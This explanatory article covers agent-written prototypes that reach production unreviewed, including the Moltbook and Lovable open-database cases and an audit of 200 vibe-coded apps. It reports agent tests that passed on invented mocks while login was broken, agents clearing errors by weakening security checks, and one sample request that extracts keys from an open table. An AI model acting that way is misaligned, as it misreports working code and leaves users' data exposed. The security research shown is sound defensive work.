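# How experimental agent-written code reaches production without a new review

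## Prototypes, production and the checks between them

A coding agent is an AI system that follows plain-language instructions to write, run and change code over many steps. People can use one to build working software in hours, and often do so just to try an idea. They might make a page to show a manager or a script to sort one spreadsheet. Some of these experiments go on to serve real users without anyone reviewing the code again. Any shortcuts in the experiment remain, such as passwords in the code, broad access rights and security logic that someone meant to finish later.

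It is hard to establish how often this happens, but researchers can count agent-built software. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They looked for traces of agents, mainly agent configuration files and commits (saved changes) that name an agent as author or co-author. At least 71.8% of 12,794 projects begun after late August 2025 had such traces, compared with 26.5% of 127,670 older projects. In an earlier paper, *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and Matricon (2026) estimated adoption at 22 to 29%.

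The new figure has a bias in each direction. The sample contains only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and Robbes and colleagues concede that this threshold may favour agent-built projects among very young ones. But users can easily switch off an agent's signature, so the count misses some agent work. The count also doesn't separate experiments from finished products, the distinction that matters here.

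### A tool built in an afternoon

Suppose a support manager at a small subscription business wants to see which customers are about to lapse. She describes the page she wants to a coding agent and accepts the code without reading most of it, a practice called vibe coding. The agent needs access to the customer database, so she pastes in an administrator's key that a colleague once sent her, and the agent writes the key into the tool's configuration file. After an afternoon's work, she has a page with a copy of 4,000 real customer records and a button that extends a subscription by a month. The page has no login, although a comment in the code reads "TODO: add login before sharing".

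She would call the renewals page a prototype, and she intended it as one. A prototype is software that someone builds to try out or show an idea, without meaning it to serve real users or hold real data. Software is in production as soon as it serves real users or holds real data, or people rely on it for real work, whatever its maker intended. The renewals page held real data from the first afternoon, so it was also in production, though she may have noticed only that it was a prototype.

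Neither definition depends on code quality. A polished demo that runs on invented customer data is still a prototype, and a carelessly written forty-line script is in production if the finance department runs it every Friday.

### The key and what it opens

The administrator's key is a secret, meaning a password, key or token that gives anyone who holds it, including a thief, access to a system. Because the agent wrote it into the configuration file, it is also a hardcoded secret, and it is copied with the code into backups, shared folders and every saved version. Deleting the line later does not remove it from older versions. The remedy is to revoke the key, which means cancelling it so that it no longer works, and to rotate it, which means replacing it with a new one. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping secrets in a separate store and supplying them when the program runs.

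The damage a leaked key can do depends on its scope, the set of actions and data that a credential or account may reach. The renewals page needs to read names, email addresses and renewal dates, and to change one of those dates. An administrator's key typically allows its holder to read and delete everything in the database. Under the rule of least privilege, each account or credential gets only the access its task needs. The page would have its own service account, an account for a program rather than a person, with rights to only those fields. A thief who found that key could still copy the email addresses but could not wipe the database.

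The administrator's key is convenient for an experiment because it works the first time. To use the narrow account instead, someone has to create it, work out which permissions the page needs and fix the errors when one is missing. Using the administrator's key would have been harmless if the data had been invented.

The missing login is a separate fault. Even if the support manager moved the key to a proper store, anyone with the page's address could still read the customer list and press the button.

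### Release checks, and what sets them off

A release check is any review, scan or approval that code must pass before it enters production. The usual checks would have caught most of the problems with the renewals page.

| Release check | What it would catch on the renewals page | What normally sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: another programmer reads the change | The missing login, the TODO comment, the key | A request to merge the change into shared code |
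| Secret scanning: a program searches code for strings that look like keys | The administrator's key | An upload to a repository that has a scanner |
| Security review: a specialist works out how an attacker could misuse the system | The open page, the scope of the key | A project plan, or a request from the team |
| Separate test and production environments: builders work with invented data and test keys | The use of real records in an experiment | Account rules that keep production keys away from builders |
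| Launch approval: a named person agrees that the software may go live | No owner, no record of whose data the page holds | A planned launch |

The right-hand column shows how an experiment can miss all five checks. The support manager works alone, so she never requests a merge. Her code sits on a laptop or in the building tool's storage, where the scanner can't reach it. There is no project plan or launch date, and she already has a production key. The checks depend on events in an ordinary software project, and none of those events occurred that afternoon, so she missed the checks without evading any rules.

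Organisations have reason to exempt experiments from full review, since reviewing every throwaway script would take more effort than writing it. The exemption becomes a problem when it still applies after the experiment ends.

IBM's OS/360 operating system project used an early system of release checks in the 1960s. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, describes it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Each programmer had an unrestricted "playpen" area for code. When a component was ready to join a larger piece, the programmer passed a copy to the manager of that piece and could no longer change the copy without permission. After testing, a version moved to a third area, where programmers touched it only to fix crippling bugs. Brooks thought this system was one of the best things the project did. It worked because code in the playpen was of little use to anyone else until it left. This isn't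 true of a web page that anyone with the link can open, because other people can use it, and be harmed by it, while it is still in the playpen.

### Four routes into production

The shortest route to production is the publish button. Many tools for vibe coding also host what they build, so the maker of the renewals page could put it on the public web by the end of the afternoon without involving anyone else. Any check on this route has to come from the tool itself. Some tools have begun to add one, such as the security scan in the app builder Lovable, according to *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), an experience report by researchers and developers who built early products by vibe coding.

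A prototype can also pass to another team. The support manager shows the page to the company's engineers and asks them to make it official. Their normal process includes review and scanning, which is an advantage over the publish button, but they may lack her knowledge of the shortcuts. They see a page that works and may assume that something else, perhaps the office network, keeps strangers out. Most of the shortcuts disappear if they treat her page as a sketch and rebuild it, but if they start from her code, they have to find each one.

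Code merged into an existing product goes through the most checks, because the merge request triggers code review and often a scan. Review is weaker when the merge is large, since a reviewer will read several thousand lines less closely than fifty. Once merged, the code immediately has the product's users, data and access rights. The industry teams behind the report by Waseem and colleagues say that agents routinely outpace human review, because one request to fix something can rewrite large parts of a program before anyone has read the previous version.

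Sometimes people come to rely on a prototype gradually, without a release. A colleague asks for the link to the renewals page. A month later finance uses its list for a forecast, and by summer nobody maintains the old report. No one decided to put the page into production, so nothing prompted a review.

This last route is much older than agents. In *Big Ball of Mud*, a paper on why so much working software is badly structured, Foote and Yoder (1997) describe how it happened to the registration system of their own conference series. The system began in 1995 as an experiment with web forms, put together from scavenged demonstration code and scripts, with probably fewer than three dozen original lines. The code was still essentially the same when it ran on four machines on two continents. One script would have become unusably slow beyond about a hundred registrations, which did not matter because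 the conference site could not hold hundreds of people. Foote and Yoder remark that developers seldom write such limits down. Similarly, a page without a login can be safe as long as it has one user and runs on one laptop, but nothing in the code enforces those limits, and they no longer hold once someone shares a link.

### Temporary code before agents

Brooks compared software with chemical engineering, where a process that works in the laboratory goes through a pilot plant before anyone builds the factory. He argued that the first version of a new system is usually barely usable, so its builders will have to discard it and start again. He advised them to "plan to throw one away" rather than promise the throwaway version to customers. Delivering that version gives the builders more time, but it makes users miserable and gives the system a bad reputation that is hard to repair even with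 a good redesign.

Twenty years later, in the anniversary-edition chapter *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) withdrew his advice to discard the first version, calling it "too simplistic". He thought the diagnosis was right but the remedy was wrong. The advice assumed that a team builds the whole system in sequence and tests it at the end, so serious flaws, including openness to malicious users, surface only after the team has paid for everything. He now preferred to start with a bare running skeleton and add one function at a time, testing at every stage. The first version then becomes the product, and its safety comes from the testing and rewriting along the way.

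In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) had already described a product built this way, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities that grew out of a working prototype. His team had revised or rewritten the mature parts many times. He compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and the interest is the time programmers lose to not-quite-right code. He adds that such code may work well and satisfy the customer completely, which is why a team can put off the rewrite for so long.

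The term "technical debt" has since widened to mean shortcuts in code that save time now and create work or risk later. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article for practitioners, extends it beyond first-time code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) include security weaknesses in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a study of how long flaws in agent-written code last. Security fits the metaphor badly, though. A clumsy design slows programmers down every week, which gives them a reason to fix it, but a missing login causes no trouble until a stranger finds the page, and the harm then falls on customers.

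Foote and Yoder were more forgiving of temporary code than Brooks. They thought it was often the right answer to a small problem and caused real trouble only "when it isn't thrown away". In their account, it stays because it works, keeping it running takes far less effort than rewriting it, and nobody finds time for the better version. It may also stay because a client sees the demonstration and orders its release. One defence they mention is writing the prototype in a language or tool that could not possibly be used for the real product.

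Another defence is to label the shortcut. When engineers on IBM's System/360 hardware made a quick repair, they used purple wire instead of the usual yellow, logged it, and removed it once the proper change was ready. Brooks wanted programmers to mark quick patches in source code just as conspicuously. Many do, with comments like the TODO on the renewals page. Researchers call shortcuts that programmers mark as temporary in the code "self-admitted technical debt".

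The labels work less well than the purple wire. In a sample of such comments, *Wait For It* (2019) found that 8% explicitly described the code as a temporary workaround. The same paper cites a finding by Zampetti and colleagues (2018) that between 20% and 50% of self-admitted debt is removed by accident, when programmers delete the whole class or method containing it. An interview study, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022), suggests one reason. One team lead managed only the debt that developers had recorded in the issue tracker and said of comments and commits, "they're not on my desk", so only people who opened the file would see a TODO.

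Such comments are still useful after something has gone wrong. The TODO shows that the login was postponed, which makes it a shortcut carried over from the prototype. Without the comment, an investigator could not easily tell such a shortcut from a mistake that would have been wrong even in a prototype.

### What agents change

Prototypes used to look unfinished, which discouraged people from putting them into production. Agents build prototypes much faster, and the results can look finished. Waseem and colleagues describe doing weeks of work in minutes and getting results that seemed ready to demonstrate, while early products that "look done" repeatedly failed basic security scans because of hardcoded secrets and missing login checks. Agents also write prototypes in the same languages and frameworks as finished products, so developers no longer default to the old safeguard of prototyping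 in a tool whose output can't be shipped.

The volume of code has grown along with the speed of writing it. Liu and colleagues cite a compiler project at the AI company Anthropic, where the company's model Claude contributed 3,957 commits and nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They think a thorough human review of all that code is unlikely at that pace. One person can now work on a scale that used to take an organisation. In the sample of new projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, one developer had created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft.

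The biggest difference from the older history is probably who builds the software. Cunningham's programmers all had at least a general knowledge of the whole program, and the programmers in Foote and Yoder's account knew that they were cutting corners. Vibe coding lets people without strong programming skills build software too, as Waseem and colleagues note with approval. The support manager does not know that her code contains a TODO, or that an administrator's key gives the page more access than it needs. She cannot review her own code, so someone else has to review it.

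She also cannot safely rely on tests that the agent writes. In one prototype that Waseem and colleagues built, the agent's login tests passed every time although the login was broken. The tests used simulated responses that the model had made up, and never ran the real login code. The team discovered the fault only when a person tried the pages by hand.

Much of this problem predates coding agents. A leaked administrator's key gives access to the same database whether a person or an agent typed it into the file, and a secret scanner finds it just as easily. Developers were already tempted to keep prototypes that worked. This evidence also doesn't show how much worse agent-built prototypes are than hand-written ones, since Waseem and colleagues report their own experience and had no hand-written prototypes to compare with.

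Their industry teams consider vibe coding suitable for internal tools and experiments, but treat it as unsafe by default for anything customers use, unless it gets extra hardening and review. The renewals page would count as an internal tool under that rule, even though it contains 4,000 customers' records.

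## Moltbook, Lovable and other apps published with open databases

The publish button lets someone release an app to strangers without a colleague reviewing it first. The best-known case is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, which went viral in late January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* names its creator as Matt Schlicht. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, quotes his post on X: "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." He said that he had a vision for the technical architecture and that AI built it.

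On 31 January, researchers at Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and read the code it sent to their browser. Within minutes they found a way to read and change every table in the production database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently. Wiz traces the exposure to a single database setting, which an engineer who knew the database service would probably have checked. Wiz does not say whether anyone reviewed the code before launch.

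### How the browser reaches the database

In a traditional web application, the browser sends a request to a program on the company's server, which identifies the user, fetches the data that user may see and sends it back. Only the server holds the database password, and the browser never connects to the database directly. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compares this to delivering people's mail to their homes instead of letting them walk around the post office.

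Writing the server program takes work, and Supabase, the service that hosted Moltbook's database, lets builders skip it. Supabase runs databases on the open-source system PostgreSQL and gives each one a web interface, the Data API, that a browser can call directly. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The visitor's browser loads the page, including the database's address and a key.
2. Code in the page sends a request to the Data API, naming the table and columns it wants, with the key attached.
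3. The Data API gives the request a role: "anon" for a visitor who has not logged in, "authenticated" for one who has.
4. PostgreSQL checks whether that role may use the table at all. Database engineers call this permission a grant.
5. PostgreSQL checks which rows the role may read or change. These rules are row-level security.

Visitors control their own browsers, so they can rewrite the request in step 2. A page may show each customer only their own order, but a customer can change the request to ask for everyone's. Only the checks in steps 4 and 5 can stop this, because a customer can still send the request when a button or column is hidden on the page.

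For years step 4 stopped almost nobody. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a new table in the standard area of an existing project starts with every privilege already granted to all the roles, including "anon". That left row-level security as the only barrier. For a table of customers, a builder could set it up like this:

```sql
alter table customers enable row level security;

create policy "own record only" on customers
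  for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The first command turns row-level security on. The second adds a rule, called a policy, that lets a logged-in user read a row only if the account number in it matches the user's own. Suppose a stranger who has not logged in asks for the whole table. The answer depends on how the builder left the settings:

| Settings on the table | What the stranger receives |
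|---|---|
| No grant for strangers | An error: permission denied |
| Grant, row-level security on, no policy | An empty list |
| Grant, row-level security on, policy limited to each row's owner | An empty list |
| Grant, row-level security on, policy that lets everyone read | Every row |
| Grant, row-level security off | Every row |

Moltbook's agents table had the settings in the bottom row. Wiz tested it with a request that amounts to this:

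```
GET /rest/v1/agents?select=name,api_key&limit=3
apikey: (the public key from Moltbook's page)
```

The query requests the names and API keys of three agents. An API key works as a password for a program, so a stranger should have received an empty list or an error. The database instead returned the keys of some of the most popular agents on the site.

The researchers then queried tables that did not exist, and the error messages included the names of real ones. They found the remaining tables through GraphQL, a second query interface that can list what a database contains. In all, Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records.

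### Why changing the key would not have helped

Supabase designs the key in the browser code to be public, and with row-level security in place it does little more than identify the project. If Schlicht had rotated the key, the site would have sent the new one to every visitor too, and the same request would have worked again. The exposure is still easy to mistake for a leaked password. Infosecurity Magazine describes the key as a "single point of failure" that gave access to the whole database, and Wiz's own summary reads much the same way.

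A secret scanner is little use here because it doesn't check whether the tables are open. It may correctly ignore the public key, or it may flag the key and lead the builder to try to fix the wrong fault.

Supabase also issues a service key for programs that run on a server. This key bypasses row-level security, so it must be kept secret. The security company Escape scanned several thousand vibe-coded apps, and Escape's *Methodology* reports that service keys were often easy to extract from the code sent to browsers. A builder whose service key is exposed needs to revoke it, because even correct row-level security won't protect the data until then.

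One of Moltbook's open tables held the agents' API keys, and another held private messages in which some agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services in plain text. Anyone who had copied those keys could keep using them after Moltbook closed public access to its database, until someone revoked them.

### Three hours of repairs

The agents table held keys for 1.5 million registered agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages in its name. Only about 17,000 people owned these agents. The database also exposed the owners' email addresses, which Moltbook kept off public profiles, and 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product. Another table held 4,060 private conversations.

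Strangers could also write to the database, as Wiz proved by changing the text of a live post. The site's readers are agents, and some might follow instructions that an attacker put into a popular post. This attack, called prompt injection, is more serious than defacement.

Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC and described the fault at 22:06. By 23:29 Moltbook had secured three tables, including agents and owners, and at 00:13 it secured four more. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that strangers could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. Wiz then found more open tables, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after Wiz had described the fault.

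The team worked quickly for a Saturday night, but each round of fixes covered the tables Wiz had named and left others open. The team could have turned on row-level security for every table and then added policies for what the site needed, though parts of the site would have stopped working until those policies were in place.

This account doesn't show whether Schlicht carried the open tables over from a prototype. That would explain the fault well, since a table of invented agents needs no protection and leaving row-level security off makes the first version easier to build. But Schlicht may also never have heard of row-level security and would then have left it off in any project. Wiz quotes no code comment, like the TODO on the renewals page, showing that someone had postponed the work.

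### The same fault in sites built with Lovable

Ten months earlier, Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, had found the same fault on Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Its maker had built it with Lovable, a Replit competitor that helps users connect their sites to Supabase. On 20 March 2025 Palmer altered one of the page's requests and got back the whole users table, with the email addresses of about 500 people.

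In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) admits that he first blamed an exposed key, then realised that Supabase makes the key public on purpose and that row-level security was missing. He writes that when he raised the problem on X, Lovable denied it, then deleted its posts and took down the site, Linkable, which later came back with a $2 fee.

The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, checked whether other sites had the same fault. They got a list of sites from Lovable Launched, the company's public showcase, through an endpoint (an address to which programs can send requests) that itself lacked row-level security. Their script opened each site's homepage, recorded the page's requests to outside services, and resent each one, changed to ask for all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected endpoints on 170 of the 1,645 sites, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone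 numbers, payment details and developers' API keys.

The true share could be higher or lower. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed any customer table used only on account pages. But some tables, such as price lists, are meant to be public, and Palmer does not explain how the script distinguished them from private ones. He also presumes that the showcase held the more polished projects. If so, sites outside it may have been worse protected, though many of them probably held no real data.

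Linkable shows why turning on row-level security is not enough. When Palmer returned in May, the site had moved its data to a new address, and the database seemed to apply its rules to logged-in users. When he removed the part of the request that identified him as logged in, none of the restrictions applied, and he could read the data and add a record marked "paid" without paying. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee maintained the site, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

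The fault that Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found in February 2026 is even less likely to be left over from a prototype. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that he examined an educational app with more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page. The app's login logic was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access, exposing 18,697 user records, 4,538 of them from student accounts. Leaving out a login might save a developer time, but reversing one has no benefit, even in a demo. Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities through Lovable's support channel, and the company closed his ticket without replying.

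### The dispute over responsibility

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March 2025. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, he says, sent no further reply. On 14 April another engineer, at the software company Palantir, posted that he had extracted debts, home addresses and API keys from several sites that Lovable recommended in 47 minutes. Palmer then gave the company 45 days' notice and on 29 May published the fault as CVE-2025-48757, its number in a shared public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

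In the meantime Lovable had released version 2.0, which added its security scan of apps before publication. Palmer found that the scan checked only whether a table had a row-level security policy, not whether the policy was right. It would have flagged Moltbook's tables but passed a table whose policy let everyone read it. A builder with no security training would reasonably take a passed scan to mean that the app was safe.

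The database entry, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), is labelled "Disputed". According to the entry, Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. NIST, the American standards agency that runs the database, has not scored the severity. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.3 out of 10, and its page, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still recorded the dispute in April 2026.

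Lovable has a reasonable case. Its customers decide what data to collect and whom to invite, and Albergotti points out that since the early web, liability has fallen on online services rather than on the tools used to build them. A CVE entry also usually describes a fault in one product. These faults were in the databases of 170 separate projects, whose owners could have fixed them without any changes to Lovable.

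Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Albergotti that novices cannot be expected to audit low-level security settings. He argued that a tool that makes it easy to put an app online should also guard against accidental exposure of private data. Masad had a commercial interest in saying this, but the number of affected sites supports his argument. If 170 projects made with the same builder have the same flaw, the builder is the obvious place to prevent it. Alex Stamos, then head of security at SentinelOne, thought that even skilled developers would struggle with direct database access and said the odds of doing it correctly were "extremely low."

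In April 2025 Lovable wrote on X that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but in the same thread it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. By late May it conceded that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security". Albergotti criticizes Lovable less for the vulnerability than for promising security while leaving customers to provide it.

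He suggests that app-building tools keep new apps in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do, until the owner decides to take them out and run them as a business. The owner would then be liable for what follows. Somebody would also once again have to decide that an experiment is ready for real users, a step that the publish button removes.

Like Lovable, Supabase left the check of an app's security to the customer. In its review of 2025, Supabase (2026) says that it secures the platform while "application-level security remains the responsibility of each customer". That may be fair as a contract, but it gives the job to the person least likely to know what row-level security is.

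### Safer defaults

Supabase has nevertheless changed many of its defaults. By the end of 2025, its dashboard turned on row-level security for every table created there. Supabase also labelled unprotected tables and emailed their owners. These measures suited people who worked in the dashboard, but coding agents usually create tables by sending commands to the database. Tables made that way still had no protection unless the agent or its user asked for it. Supabase offered a one-click setting to protect these tables automatically, but the builder had to know about it.

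In 2026 Supabase also began to remove easy ways of finding a database's tables. From 11 March it started blocking requests that used the older type of public key to download a full description of the database (*Breaking Change*, 2026). It also planned to stop enabling GraphQL by default in new projects. Wiz had used GraphQL to map Moltbook's tables. These changes make an open table harder to find but do not restrict access to it, and an attacker can still read table names in the requests that the app's own web page makes.

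The most important change is to step 4, the grant. On 28 April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that the Data API would no longer reach new tables automatically and that builders would have to grant access to each one explicitly. The change would roll out gradually to new projects from 30 May and reach existing ones on 30 October. A change log on Coveralls (2026) shows that by 10 June Supabase's developers had changed their local tools to match the new default.

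According to Supabase, when it launched, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security along the way, so making new tables reachable immediately was just a convenience. Now agents and scripts create many of the tables, often without anyone reading the changes. Because the old default relied on a human review that Supabase never enforced, that check could disappear without anyone removing it.

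Under the new default, a table the builder forgot to configure returns an error instead of its contents. This is much better, because the builder notices the problem at once and strangers can't read the data. Two gaps remain. Existing tables keep their old grants, so an app that was open before the change stays open until someone closes it. The error message also includes the exact command that would grant the missing access, so that an agent can fix the error itself.

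An agent that runs only that command may make a table of customers readable to every visitor, because granting access does not turn on row-level security. Supabase tells builders to treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as one unit, and its instructions for agents include the grant step. Its announcement gives no figures on how often agents follow the whole procedure.

### Counting exposed apps

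Palmer's script covered only one platform's showcase, so it doesn't show how common such faults are elsewhere. Researchers at Escape started with about 4,000 apps from the same Lovable showcase, then added others from Reddit discussions and from Shodan, a search engine for computers connected to the internet. They removed duplicates, dead sites and plain landing pages.

Secondary accounts disagree about the size of this sample. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives 1,400 apps, but Escape itself gives 5,600 and never mentions 1,400. Escape's own figure is the one to use. Escape found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, which is about one for every three apps in a sample of 5,600 but more than one per app in a sample of 1,400. Neither ratio gives the share of apps with a vulnerability, since one app can have many. Escape's account also includes a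 figure of 14,600, but this counts "assets", which include servers and programming interfaces as well as apps.

The scanner collected keys and database addresses from the code that each site sent to browsers. A second tool used these to test the programming interfaces. Where a login check seemed to be missing, Escape repeated requests with the credentials removed or altered to see whether the data still came back. People checked some of the results by hand. Besides the vulnerabilities, the team counted more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. The team found the medical records even though it had left out sites it could recognise as health-related.

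Escape calls its results a lower bound because it avoided aggressive tests that might have damaged live sites. That is fair for the apps it scanned, but the results may not apply to all vibe-coded apps, since showcases and forums favour apps that people promote and most of the sample came from Lovable. Escape's results are also not independent of Palmer's, because both drew on the same showcase.

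Neither scan was designed to find internal company tools like the renewals page. The Israeli security firm Red Access came across some while studying unauthorised AI use by its customers' employees. In May 2026 it reported more than 380,000 publicly accessible assets on Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access's own article, published by The Hacker News (2026), says instead that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget also gives the lower figure.

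About 40% of the apps that looked corporate held exposed sensitive data, but these exposed apps made up only around half a percent of everything Red Access counted. Neither figure is a failure rate for company tools built with agents, because the search covered only what was publicly reachable and would have missed any tool behind a working login. Netlify also hosts ordinary hand-written websites, so the total may include sites that no agent built.

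Axios checked several of the apps itself. One listed active clinical trials across the United Kingdom, another showed a Brazilian bank's internal finances, and a third contained full customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. Red Access also described a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Some of the apps Axios saw went offline within days, after the companies heard about them.

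Many of these apps had a simpler fault than Moltbook's, in that a visitor often needed only the web address to get in. Moltbook's pages hid the private data, and the researchers had to alter a request to reach it. On some platforms a new app was public unless its maker changed the setting, and search engines had indexed many of the pages. Some apps even gave every visitor administrator rights. Row-level security might have limited what strangers saw, but these apps first needed a login, as the renewals page did.

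The platforms disputed the findings. Masad told Axios that Replit users choose whether an app is public, and that it is expected that anyone can open a public one. Base44 said that two of the apps were public by their owners' choice, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate the rest. Lovable also complained that it had received no addresses. Their objection is reasonable, since an app can be open on purpose and the count of 380,000 does not measure harm. It is much weaker for the hospital's patient conversations, which nobody would publish deliberately.

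Some of these leaks were larger because the apps had access to more data than they needed. Tom Levi of the security firm CYE told TechTarget that employees who build internal tools "may connect an entire folder when the tool only needs five fields." Least privilege would limit a stranger to reading those five fields, although the page would still have no login.

### What the counts cannot attribute to agents

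Nearly everyone who produced these numbers had a commercial interest in them. Wiz, Escape and Red Access sell security products, and Red Access ends its article by inviting readers to request an audit. Palmer worked for a competitor of Lovable. These interests give the companies a reason to prefer large totals and to describe an old kind of mistake as a new category of risk, but they don't make the exposures false. Lovable conceded shortcomings in its own post, Moltbook fixed what Wiz reported, and Axios saw several of Red Access's examples for itself.

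The scans show how many vibe-coded apps have open databases, but not whether coding agents caused the problem. That would require a comparison with hand-written apps of similar age and purpose that use the same database service. Supabase's old defaults applied to human programmers too, and an inexperienced programmer in a hurry could have published the same open table. The academic audit in the next section examines more closely what goes wrong in live apps and what prevents it.

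Nothing in Tea's account of its July 2025 leak suggests that a coding agent wrote the exposed system, although many people online blamed vibe coding. Tea is an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. Strangers copied about 72,000 images from a storage area that anyone could read, including selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their identity. Tea said that the files came from an old storage system and belonged to users who had joined before February 2024. That was a year before the term "vibe coding" existed and before agents that build whole apps were in common use. A programmer may still have had some help from an AI tool.

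## An audit of 200 live apps and a test of what prevents their flaws

The scans of Lovable's showcase examined apps from the outside, so they could detect an open database but not its cause. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined the source code and commits of 200 live apps. They could trace a flaw to the commit that introduced it, and sometimes found the reason in a comment beside the faulty line. They then had an agent rebuild 70 of the flawed features under different instructions to learn which instructions prevented the flaw.

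### From 74,800 projects to 1,186 flaws

The researchers searched GitHub for the configuration folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, and for a tag that Lovable writes into its pages. The search returned 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large ones, which left 38,078. They then kept the 9,041 projects in which an agent had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the code.

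The 90% rule shows who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. Deng and colleagues infer that review was rare because the median project took only 8.4 days from first commit to last. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not observe how anyone worked, and a developer can read through a small app in a week. *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of whether coding agents learn from their security failures, cites a direct count for a different kind of project, popular repositories, where 58.2% of agent-written merge requests had no explicit review. People building alone probably review even less.

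Web apps made up 8,695 of the 9,041 projects, and 984 of those had a working public address. The audit covers a random sample of 200 of these 984 apps. Some may be demonstrations with few or no users. The sample includes only apps whose makers published the code. Company tools such as the renewals page are normally private, and their rate of flaws could be quite different.

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, each audited every app twice, with a different security skill each time. A skill is a package of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The four audits took about 128 hours of computing time, or 39 minutes per app, and produced 11,150 reports. After merging the many duplicates and dropping flaws that no agent had introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty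 code and tried to construct a harmless attack on the live site. It rejected 838 candidates. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 1,287 and accepted 1,186.

This standard is stricter than a raw scanner count. The rules for dismissing a report, listed in an earlier version of the paper, exclude missing security headers (settings a site sends to make browsers more cautious), outdated packages whose faulty part the app never uses, and gaps in an app's own checks that row-level security covers. The total can still be too low, because it leaves out any flaw that all four audits missed.

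Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one flaw. The researchers rated 780 of the 1,186 flaws (65.77%) Critical or High. Many were broken access control, where an app lets people see or do things they should not, or injection, where it runs an outsider's text as if it were code. Authentication failures, where an app does not properly check who someone is, were also common. One healthcare platform exposed a large volume of customer information, and a second flaw would have let an attacker run commands on its server and take it over.

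Small apps were not much safer. In the earlier version of the audit, apps of up to 2,000 lines averaged about two flaws each. They had 1.62 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.06 in apps of more than 100,000 lines. Only 14 apps were in the smaller group, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but even a short program can lack a login.

The audit has no comparison group of hand-written apps. As a stand-in, the earlier version used figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance. It reported broken access control in 75.5% of the vibe-coded apps, compared with OWASP's rate of 3.74%. The gap is weak evidence that agents write less secure code than people do, because OWASP's figures come from different apps and different tests. Four AI audits followed by manual review would probably find a rate far above 3.74% in hand-written apps too.

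### Eight causes

To find out why each flaw arose, two of the researchers read the faulty code, its commits and any nearby comments, and each described the cause in their own words. They then merged their descriptions into eight "failure modes".

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rules | The code lacks a protection that it needed but nobody asked for | 658 |
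| Demo-oriented design | The design relies on an insecure mechanism that is good enough for showing the app | 174 |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent cleared an error by weakening or bypassing a security check | 100 |
| Steps left to the user | The app is safe only if the user does something at release, and the user did not | 72 |
| Forgotten obligations | The code marks a security task as unfinished, and nobody returned to it | 50 |
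| Incomplete change propagation, hallucination and insecure instructions | See below | 132 together |

Incomplete change propagation means an agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it. In the app FrameOps, an agent added an API key check to a new group of addresses, but 11 older addresses still accepted requests from anyone.

Hallucination here means the code relies on something that does not exist. One project called an encryption function that its software library lacks. Every call failed, but the surrounding code suppressed the error and the app kept running without encryption. Most such mistakes break something visible, so people fix them during development.

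In some cases, the user gave the agent insecure instructions. In one project's instruction file, the user told the agent to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along the alphabet, so that the key could go safely into GitHub. The agent complied. The researchers could identify such cases only when the instruction survived in the project, so there may have been more.

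### Three shortcuts in code

In an app called BoxCostPro, the code that signs users in looks like this, slightly shortened:

```js
app.post('/api/auth/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(req.body.email)
  // TODO: Add password verification here ...
  // For now, just log them in.
  req.login({ userId: user.id }, ...)
})
```

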